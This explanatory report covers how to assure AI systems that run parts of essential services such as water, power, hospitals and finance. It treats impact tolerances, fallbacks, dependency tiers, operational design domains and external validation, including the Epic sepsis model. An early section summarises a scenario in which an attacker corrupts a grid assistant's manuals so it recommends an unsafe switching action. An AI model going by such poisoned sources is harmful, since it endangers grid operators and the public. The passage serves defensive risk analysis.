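# AI in essential services: evidence from the operating environment, limits on authority and tested fallbacks

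## What has to be shown before an AI system runs part of an essential service

An essential service is one whose interruption quickly threatens life, health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals, emergency calls or payments. Many writers use the term "critical infrastructure" instead. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security from the Australian science agency CSIRO, defines critical infrastructure in nearly the same terms and adds that its systems depend on one another, contain old equipment and tolerate little failure.

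Computers have controlled essential services for decades. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, and much of it follows rules that engineers wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) now works alongside those rules and sometimes replaces them. The term covers everything from a statistical model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand to a system that plans and carries out a task by itself.

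Anyone who proposes that an AI system run part of an essential service must show three things before it goes live. The first is that the system works in its operating environment, meaning the actual site, equipment, data, users and workload, including rare conditions. The second is that something outside the AI limits what it can do. The third is that the service can carry on when the AI fails or somebody withdraws it. Engineers use the term "assurance" for gathering this evidence and judging whether it is sufficient. Assurance usually produces an assurance case, which is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment.

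### What AI does in these services

Forecasting is AI's oldest role in essential services. Electric utilities use models to predict demand and the weather, and those in New York also predict outages, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting. A planner reads the forecast and decides which power stations to run the next day, so the model doesn't control any equipment directly.

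An AI system that advises recommends a specific action, and a person decides. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is evaluating such tools in its own operating centre with Amazon Web Services. AZoM reports in *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* that the tools could help grid operators choose where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing through a hurricane.

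An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm. Thapa and colleagues work through a scenario in which a grid company's assistant draws on engineering manuals and incident tickets, and an attacker corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator short of time accepts it. AI authority is the set of actions a system can carry out without a person or another system agreeing first. This assistant formally has none, but its output still determines what happens to the grid.

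Some AI systems do act on their own, within limits. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings. RAND's researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe and found that this software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A hypothetical water utility might similarly use AI to set the chlorine dose at 40 treatment sites. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much makes the water unfit to drink, so the limits on the dose matter a good deal.

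An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and operates other software to do so. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents for parts of its interconnection studies, which establish whether the grid can take a new power station or a new large customer. The agents prepare the data and run the engineers' own simulation software. Amazon Web Services, which sells the agents, told T&D World that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours (*AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*). Duke's engineers make all the final decisions, and this planning work is done well before anything connects to the grid. Agents that help to run a grid are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, has a research award for its "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", one of 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July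 2026 (POWER, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

How much is at stake depends on more than a system's role. A forecast of which patients will deteriorate overnight, for example, may matter more than an agent that files invoices. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a planning guide for electric utilities, accordingly sorts AI uses into four levels by the severity of their consequences, and separately by how ready the technology is.

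### How widely each role is in use

Nobody has a full count of AI uses in essential services. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports limited visibility of where operators use AI and how far they depend on it. Connecticut's attorney general knows that his state's utilities use AI but complains that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use within 60 days and to report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Until such inventories become public and comparable, the evidence consists mostly of surveys.

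Finance has the most detailed survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority, drew answers from 196 firms, 86% of which use AI. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, so they describe those firms and not the sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of the agents recommend an action, and a person carries it out.

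A report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, seems to contradict this. It found agents in 62% of financial firms, and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys covered different firms, and "autonomy" requires much less than "broad autonomy": an agent that sends a routine reply without approval could count as autonomous but be far from broadly autonomous. A narrower figure from the Bank's survey is more useful for an essential service. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin.

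In 2024, 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) built into their patient record systems, and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM's summary of a national survey of 2,174 hospitals. These figures don't show what the hospitals allow the software to do.

The energy figures are less reliable. Honeywell, which sells industrial control equipment, polled 300 decision-makers and others with influence in US energy and related industries. According to Tech Monitor, 85% said their organisations were using or piloting AI, and 12% regarded it as a critical part of operations. The 85% includes pilots, so the 12% is probably closer to actual dependence. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that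 uneven outputs and poor audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

AI systems already commonly act without prior approval in one area, cyber defence. In a 2026 survey of critical infrastructure by the security firm Bridewell, 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. Such a response may include disconnecting a machine from the network, which interrupts the service if that machine runs a pump.

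The surveys and cases suggest that AI is now commonly used for forecasting and advice, and more narrowly for automatic action, and that agents are common in offices but rare in control systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies describe a similar split in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with predictive models typically in the layers close to the equipment and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) in the business networks above.

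### How AI fails unlike conventional control software

An engineer writes the rules for a conventional controller, such as starting the pump when the tank falls below two metres. Another engineer can read that rule and test it on either side of the two-metre mark. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from data, without a written rule for each case. Inspecting the numbers inside it rarely tells an engineer how it will respond to conditions that its data did not contain, which are often the conditions that matter most. RAND's researchers warn that a model may make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly, and CISA notes that data on rare safety-related situations are hard to collect.

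A learned model can also fail without any obvious sign. When its surroundings change, its outputs get worse but still arrive on time and in the usual format, which is called silent degradation. Conventional software can fail quietly too, as when a sensor slowly drifts out of calibration, but when it crashes, the screen freezes or an alarm sounds. CISA treats silent degradation as a known risk of AI in industrial plants, and a change in the production process can be enough to cause it. Suppose the invented water utility starts drawing from a river with more organic matter, which uses up chlorine. Doses that suited the old source are now too low, but the AI's status light stays green.

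Engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. Passing a test once shows that such a system can give the right answer, but the test must be repeated many times to find out how often it does. However, a predictive model that nobody retrains normally gives the same output for the same input, so a buyer needs to know which kind of system is on offer.

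An AI system can also depend heavily on its supplier. A utility could often leave an old controller program alone for years, but if a model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can alter or retire it without anyone on site doing anything. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, according to CISA, which advises operators to secure control over when AI features are on or off. In British finance, third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank of England's survey rate as most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Many firms also described their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, yet Lewis Silkin report that only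 a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

### Why one kind of evidence cannot stand in for another

The water utility shows how an impressive test result can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI sets a new dose every 15 minutes, which is 96 doses a day at each site and 3,840 across the 40 sites, and that 99.9% of the doses are right. About four doses a day are then wrong, and if they occur at random, the water already in the tanks will dilute most of the errors. But about 1,400 doses would be wrong over a year, and if they all occurred in a row at one site, that site would dose wrongly for more than 14 days while the utility's annual accuracy was still 99.9%.

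An enforced limit would help here. This is a bound on the AI's authority that holds whatever the AI outputs, because something outside the AI imposes it. A simple controller could refuse any dose outside a fixed range. This would stop a gross overdose, but it would let through a dose within the range that is too low for today's water. The controller also could not choose a dose if the AI stopped.

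The utility needs a fallback for that, meaning an arrangement for continuing the service, fully or in reduced form, without the AI. Even a good fallback, with trained staff and dosing tables at every site, would not help during those 14 days, because nobody would have noticed that anything was wrong. Conversely, if the AI doses perfectly all year but the link to the supplier fails one night, its accuracy record will not help a utility that has no other way to set a dose.

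Evidence about a single system is also incomplete because its operating environment includes other people's systems. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of grid operators with AI. Beyond some point, the whole grid performed worse. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these actions and respond. These results come from simulations, not a working grid, but they show how an AI system might pass every test at its own site and still cause problems for other operators.

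### Why an off switch is not a fallback

An override is the ability to stop the AI or reverse its action. People easily mistake it for a fallback, perhaps because in older plants an override came with a fallback. An operator who switched a pump from automatic to manual then ran it by hand, as she had done the week before.

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, describes an imaginary electricity control room where operators no longer practise the task, other sources of information have disappeared, and procedures assume that automated analysis is always available. Operators can still switch the AI off, but they then lose a capability they depend on and have nothing to replace it. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but CISA also warns about the loss of manual skills and asks operators to make sure that any process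 using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control.

The water utility's override might work perfectly, stopping the AI from setting doses at all 40 sites within a second of a supervisor pressing a button. The dosing pumps would then either hold their last setting or shut down, depending on how someone configured them years ago. Holding is tolerable for as long as the water stays the same, but shutting down sends out untreated water unless the supply stops too. To do better than either, the utility needs a recent reading from each site, a table for converting it into a dose, and enough staff who remember how to use both. If it gave up its sampling rounds when the AI arrived, it has no way to operate once the AI is stopped.

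In some services, stopping the system immediately interrupts the service, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when driverless taxis stood still in the streets during a power cut. At the water utility, some time passes after someone presses the stop button before the water becomes unsafe to drink. Whether that is enough time depends on the fallback and on the utility's impact tolerance, which is the most disruption a service may suffer before the harm becomes unacceptable.

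## Setting the requirement: how much disruption the service can bear

An impact tolerance sets the time within which a fallback must restore the service. A water utility cannot judge whether a few operators with dosing tables are enough until it has decided how long its customers can go without properly treated water. It should therefore set the tolerance before it chooses an AI system or designs a fallback.

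The method comes from British finance. Banks, payment firms and investment exchanges had until March 2025 to map and test their important services, so that each service could stay within a tolerance the firm had set for disruption. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026), which reviews progress since then, places the tolerance at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or endanger the financial system. These duties apply only to financial firms, but a power company or a hospital could follow the same steps by naming the service, listing every AI component it relies on, setting the tolerance and rating each dependency.

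### Trustworthy systems and services that survive

Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, adapts this method to AI in *The AI Resilience Gap*. Shelby first contrasts two families of rules and standards. The "trustworthy AI" family concerns whether an AI system is safe, fair, transparent and accountable. It includes the EU's AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. The "operational resilience" family concerns the service and assumes from the start that systems will fail. It includes the British rules for financial firms and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

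Trustworthy-AI rules treat a harmful, biased or unexplained output as a failure, while resilience rules are concerned with a service that stops or cannot recover. Trustworthy-AI rules mainly require suppliers to provide documents, whereas resilience rules treat a supplier as a possible cause of many firms failing at once. A firm could therefore comply fully with the AI Act while an important service depends on one outside model that it cannot replace.

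Shelby blames the way firms divide the work. Data scientists and model-risk teams look after trustworthiness, resilience teams look after continuity, and he writes that the two groups rarely share a register of systems. He gives no figures for this, but any organisation can check whether it is true of its own teams by comparing its AI inventory with its continuity plans.

### Naming the service and finding the AI inside it

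The service is what the customer receives. For the invented water utility, that is safe drinking water at the tap, not "chlorine dosing" or "the dosing platform". If the utility named the platform as the service, its tolerance for disruption would measure only whether the software was running.

The FCA rulebook chapter *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* tells firms to treat each distinct service separately. It also lists factors to weigh when choosing these services, including how many customers depend on the service, how vulnerable they are, how quickly they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere. Households, for example, can't easily switch to another water company. A dialysis clinic may need a shorter tolerance for disruption than an office block on the same main, so the utility might treat the clinic's supply as a separate service.

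Listing the AI components is harder. Shelby wants the register to cover AI that the firm built, AI inside products it bought, and models it uses over the internet. He expects gaps because AI often enters at a more detailed level than service catalogues cover, as when a supplier adds it to an existing product or a project team connects it to a workflow without telling anyone.

A buyer can close some of these gaps by contract. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to make suppliers describe every AI feature, disclose where the models run and provide a software bill of materials (a list of the components inside a product). Suppliers should also warn customers if they see signs that the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies want the inventory to include both the AI and any equipment that relies on it.

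Suppose the utility's chlorine sensors correct their readings with a learned model from the company that also supplies the dosing AI. An inventory of "AI systems" would probably omit the sensors, even though the utility relies on them to detect a wrong dose. One faulty update from the supplier could make both the dose and the sensor readings wrong.

### Setting a tolerance for outage

In *Impact tolerances*, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells the British banks and insurers it supervises to set their tolerance by assuming that a disruption has already happened, ignoring its cause and probability. A firm may then imagine the service being unavailable for longer and longer periods until the harm would no longer be bearable. It must set its tolerance within that limit.

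Leaving out probability prevents a team that trusts its AI from justifying a longer outage on the ground that outages will be rare. Customers without water are no better off because the outage was unlikely. The PRA also tells firms to leave out frequency and consider a single disruption. But a system that failed for three hours every week would never breach a four-hour tolerance, so an operator needs a separate target for how often failures may occur.

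Every tolerance must include a length of time. Firms must also consider adding other measures, such as the volume of transactions interrupted or the share of normal capacity lost. The tolerance must also hold at peak demand, and firms should allow for related services that might fail at the same time.

The water utility is an invented example in which AI sets the chlorine dose at 40 sites. If dosing fails, tanks in the network hold enough properly treated water to keep substandard water from reaching customers for 4 hours. If correct dosing resumes within that time, the tanks dilute the substandard water enough to meet the standard. An operator needs 45 minutes to set one site by hand, and 6 operators are on shift.

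The utility can now write its tolerance for outage:

- If the AI stops setting doses, correct dosing must resume at every affected site within 4 hours, whatever the cause and whatever the time of day or year.

Customers drain a water utility's tanks faster on a hot afternoon, so the utility bases its tolerance for disruption on those conditions. If it finds that substandard water would reach customers after 3 hours on such an afternoon, the tolerance is 3 hours.

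### Setting a tolerance for wrong answers

A tolerance stated only in hours of outage misses silent degradation, in which the AI keeps answering but its answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose scores gradually become unreliable after the lender moves into a new group of customers, unlike those in the model's data. The model still processes every application promptly and every availability indicator shows normal, so by the lender's own measure no disruption has occurred. Engineers who work on large computer networks call this kind of fault "grey failure", meaning that a component is neither working properly nor plainly broken.

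The utility's records would look equally reassuring, because a site that dosed wrongly for 14 days, as in the earlier example, would show no outage.

Shelby argues that the resilience rules were not designed to detect such failures. That is a little harsh, since the FCA already tells firms to consider any loss of data integrity when they set a tolerance, and the PRA allows measures other than time. A firm could therefore base a tolerance on correctness. But it could also consider data integrity, set the tolerance only in hours, and never notice that a model was giving wrong answers.

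To set a tolerance for correctness, an operator needs a quantity that people can measure without the AI. For water, an obvious candidate is the chlorine residual, the chlorine left after some has reacted with germs and organic matter. US regulators already set limits for it. Under *§ 141.72 Disinfection* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the residual in water entering the network from surface sources may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than 4 hours. The maximum for chlorine is 4.0 milligrams per litre, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, *Maximum residual disinfectant levels*.

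The invented utility can borrow both figures:

- At no site may the residual in water entering the network stay below 0.2 or above 4.0 milligrams per litre for more than 4 hours, counted from the first wrong dose.

The two 4-hour periods match by coincidence. The American rule limits how long weakly treated water may enter the network, while the utility's figure depends on the size of its tanks. A utility with smaller tanks would need a shorter period than the rule allows.

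The 4 hours are counted from the first wrong dose, so they include the time it takes to notice the error. An alarm can alert staff when an AI system stops, but if its doses drift, hours may pass before anyone knows. Setting the dose by hand at a single site takes 45 minutes, which leaves 3 hours and 15 minutes for somebody to notice the error and reach the site.

The tolerance also has to apply to each site and to a continuous period, because an annual average can hide a long run of errors at one site. At one dose every 15 minutes, 16 wrong doses in a row would use up the 4 hours.

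Many services have no direct measurement like the chlorine residual. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients by urgency may learn only days later which rankings were wrong, and a lender may wait years to see who defaults. Shelby suggests watching for changes in the incoming data and regularly giving the model test cases with known answers. He also wants the firm to decide in advance "how bad is too bad", so that a set level of error triggers the fallback. These checks are weaker than a direct measurement because a model can do well on old test cases and still rank this week's patients badly.

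Once an operator knows that the answers are wrong, it may have to choose between a bad service and none. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data, and it doesn't want a tolerance to force firms into the wrong choice. Water suppliers face a similar choice. Where an American supplier doesn't filter its surface water, the eCFR rule requires either backup dosing equipment with its own power supply or an automatic shut-off whenever the disinfectant residual falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. If the state finds that a shut-off would endanger health or hinder firefighting, the supplier must install the backup equipment. The invented utility therefore also needs a tolerance for loss of supply, or its staff will have to weigh the risk of unsafe water against the need for water to fight fires during the emergency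 itself.

### Rating each dependency

Once a tolerance is set, the operator can judge how much the loss of each AI component would matter. Shelby does this with a grid. One axis is criticality, rated high or low, which reflects how much the component contributes to an important service and how much of the tolerance its failure would use up. The other axis is substitutability, which has three classes. A component is "substitutable" if the operator could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, within the tolerance. It is "irreducible" if no workable fallback exists. The grid yields four tiers.

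| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment that Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Obtain assurance from the provider, plan for exit and continuity, inform the board, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch that it doesn't spread into critical services |
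| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby works through three dependencies at an imaginary British financial firm. One is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions. It is highly critical, but it belongs in Tier 2 because the firm has kept a contact centre with enough staff to take over. Shelby worries that managers will see quiet phones and cut the contact centre, which would push the chatbot towards Tier 1 even if the software hadn't changed.

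The firm has also replaced its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other method, the model is in Tier 1. Drift in the model could let suspicious payments through or block legitimate ones without causing an outage. The model might not be in Tier 1 if the firm maintained the old rules as a fallback. Engineers who had assessed only the model's accuracy could easily have approved it without asking what had happened to the old rules.

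The remaining dependency is an outside company whose model powers the chatbot, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Shelby writes that perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all if the provider failed, so it should assess the provider as a whole. He rated the chatbot as highly critical two paragraphs earlier, which suggests that these ratings depend heavily on who makes them. Such shared providers are common. In the Bank of England's latest survey, the three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models over the internet for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin. The FCA recognises that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance if a major supplier had a significant outage.

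Shelby insists that a fallback does not count if it exists only on paper, without staff or equipment. If a firm has let its manual process decay, the dependency is irreducible "whatever the register claims". The tier therefore depends on what staff can do today and can change when two experienced people retire.

The water utility's dosing AI clearly has high criticality. If it fails at one site, an operator can take over in 45 minutes, well within the 4 hours, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. If it fails at all 40 sites at once, the tier depends on whether 6 operators can take over every site in time. The utility should list the system as Tier 1 until it has calculated whether they can and tested the result.

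The example also shows a weakness in the grid. Shelby ties "degradable" to the impact tolerance, but "substitutable" only to acceptable effort and time. The utility might accept taking six months to find another supplier, but that would not help customers whose water becomes unsafe this afternoon. Tier 2 includes both that slow replacement and a manual method that is ready in under an hour. An operator can fix this by holding both to the same deadline.

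Shelby acknowledges several other limits. The ratings are qualitative, and he would like a numerical score for the effort and time that a replacement takes. He developed the framework for Britain and Europe and drew all his examples from finance. Monitoring for drift is much harder when somebody else owns the model and may change it without notice. The paper reports no trial at a real firm, so nobody yet knows whether firms that use the grid keep their services running better, or whether two assessors would put the same system in the same tier. An operator could easily test whether assessors agree by asking two teams to rate its systems separately.

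### Measuring dependence across a sector

One firm cannot see how many others rely on the same provider. Regulators could find out, but few have looked closely. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. Many of the authorities that replied, from 19 jurisdictions, asked firms about AI from outside suppliers. Only a few tried to establish how critical it was, and those mostly relied on the firms' own ratings. The board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily firms could switch to an alternative.

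The FSB proposes useful indicators, including the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider, the number of competing providers, and the cost and time of switching. Switching time is especially useful to an individual operator, which can compare it directly with its impact tolerance.

Outside finance, the main effort is in the UK, led by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists "critical overreliance" as one of four priority research areas for its societal resilience team. AISI is concerned that a country that depends too heavily on AI to manage power grids, supply chains or telecommunications could suffer accidents or widespread failures. The team planned to map where organisations use advanced AI and to develop indicators of the risk.

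RAND Europe is working with the institute on such indicators for critical infrastructure. The project separates how much AI an organisation uses, what makes that use fragile, and how mature its safeguards are. A simple count of AI systems would mix these together. Fragility might come from dependence on one supplier, staff losing their skills, or failures that spread between connected systems. The indicators would therefore distinguish a water company that uses AI at every site but has a well-practised manual method from one that uses AI at three sites but has no staff who remember how to dose by hand.

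The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications. They are using documents, interviews, surveys and exercises about future scenarios, and checking the framework in workshops with operators and regulators. In early December 2026 RAND Europe still described the framework as under development and appears to have published no results. Water and power companies therefore have no common measure for comparing their dependence on AI with anyone else's.

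## Describing the operating environment and judging evidence from elsewhere

The water utility's tolerances apply at any hour and in any season, but nobody can test an AI system in every possible condition. A supplier tries its system at particular plants, with particular sensors and weather. The utility therefore needs to write down the conditions in which it approves the AI to set doses. It can then check whether the supplier's evidence covers those conditions, and its staff will know when the approval no longer applies.

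### Writing down the conditions

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles already write such a description. They call it an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which they designed the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A driverless taxi's domain might be the dry streets of one city. If snow falls there, the operating environment has moved outside the domain.

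In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the operating domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

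In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) extends the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks before its use is defined. The proposed description covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise (such as a sensor or the training data), characteristics such as race and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors work through combinations of these and ask what could go wrong in each. For a skin-cancer classifier, combining "training data" with "race" shows that the model may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data included too few images of it.

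Operators of essential services also have to describe conditions that matter less on a road, such as old equipment and emergency workloads. The invented water utility might approve its dosing AI as follows (all figures are invented).

| Condition | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Pumps and controllers of the models that the supplier tested | A site with a replacement pump, until staff have checked it |
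| Data sources | Readings from the site's own sensors, less than 15 minutes old | Missing, late or estimated readings |
| Population | Households and ordinary businesses | The separate supply to a dialysis clinic |
| Workload | Flow up to the highest on record for a hot afternoon | Any higher flow |
| Water and weather | Water at 4 to 22°C, with 1 to 6 milligrams of organic carbon per litre | Water outside either range |
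| Degraded sensors | Two chlorine sensors that agree within 0.1 milligrams per litre | A larger disagreement, or only one working sensor |
| Emergencies | A power cut of less than an hour, on backup power | A burst main, a large fire or a switch to another water source |
| Attack | None suspected | Any suspected intrusion or false reading |

The utility has to define an attack by events, such as a warning from its security team. A range of values won't work, because an attacker who controls a sensor can send false readings that look normal.

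A list like this will always omit something. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a driving standard that lets engineers choose between a restrictive mode, which excludes anything they did not list, and a permissive mode, which includes it. The restrictive mode is safer for an essential service, since a utility's staff may not think of wildfire ash in a reservoir until it happens. But it also takes the AI out of use in unlisted conditions that would have been harmless, and staff have to dose by hand each time.

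### Turning a condition into a measurable boundary

A description of the operating environment that just says "heavy rain" is too vague to check. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for guidance that NIST is preparing for critical infrastructure, gives the example of a plant-monitoring AI whose operators watch for changes outside its "verified regions of validity". The operators need those regions defined in numbers to recognise such changes.

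*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a domain includes the relations between conditions as well as the range of each one. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, so a speed that is safe on a clear day may be wrong in a storm.

The same problem could easily arise in the water utility's table. Suppose the supplier's records come from a river that floods in summer. They cover water from 4 to 22°C and organic carbon from 1 to 6 milligrams per litre, which matches the approved ranges. The utility's river floods in winter, when the water is at 5°C and contains 5 milligrams of organic carbon per litre. Both values are within range, but the supplier has no record of them occurring together. This combination makes disinfection difficult because chlorine kills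 germs more slowly in cold water and the organic matter uses up the chlorine.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, compute a boundary from recorded data that can exclude such gaps. They treat each recorded condition as an anchor point and score a new condition from 0 to 1 by how close it is to each anchor. They then combine the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)), where αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2)

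Here x is the new condition, N is the number of anchors and dᵢ is the distance from x to anchor i, scaled so that degrees and milligrams are comparable. The combined score, α(x), is high if x is close to at least one anchor.

Suppose a difference of 3°C or of 1 milligram of organic carbon counts as one unit of distance, and the supplier's two nearest records are 5°C with 2 milligrams and 18°C with 5 milligrams. The winter flood is 3 units from the first record and 4.3 from the second, so its combined score is about 0.01. An ordinary winter day, at 6°C with 2.5 milligrams, is 0.6 units from the first record and scores about 0.83.

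Engineers must also choose the lowest score that counts as inside the domain. Christensen and colleagues derive it from a "false-exclusion budget", the share of normal conditions that the boundary may wrongly exclude. With a budget of 5%, the engineers set aside some normal records and choose the score that about 95% of them reach. If they also have records known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the area around the closest anchors until all of those records fall outside.

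The method was tested on artificial data and one aviation case. The boundary shows where data exist, not where the AI gives good answers. A condition that occurred once extends the boundary as far as one that occurred a thousand times. Somebody also has to choose what to measure, since a boundary based on temperature and organic carbon won't detect a new pesticide in the river.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that limits written for a whole system don't always match the limits of the model's data. Engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions. The utility therefore needs both the table, which its staff can read and challenge, and a computed boundary, which software can check whenever the AI sets a dose.

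### Why a good record may not transfer

Once the utility has written down its operating conditions, it can compare them with the supplier's results. Much of the detailed evidence on how AI performs at new sites comes from medicine. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 deep-learning algorithms performed worse on outside data, and about a quarter performed substantially worse.

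*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for such declines: patients differ between sites, measurements differ, and both change over time. It illustrates the effect of measurement with a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model's AUROC was 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and medical history, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which suggests that the model had relied heavily on signs of which scanner produced the image and very little on the bones themselves.

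Change over time may affect only part of a model's performance. Researchers checked EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a hospital that only wanted to know which patients were at greatest risk might not have noticed the change. A dosing AI has to get the actual number right, so the utility should not accept a good ranking as evidence that it does.

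### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it caught) was 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only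 about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The cases it caught included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

Epic had reported figures equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). Karandeep Singh, a senior researcher on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

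A model's measured accuracy also depends on which predictions are counted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and calculated a sepsis model's AUROC in three ways. It was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped before doctors had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model took account of antibiotic orders, so it may have been detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A buyer who saw only the 0.87 would have expected useful warnings.

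The model's accuracy also varied across nine hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In data from more than 800,000 patient encounters, it performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

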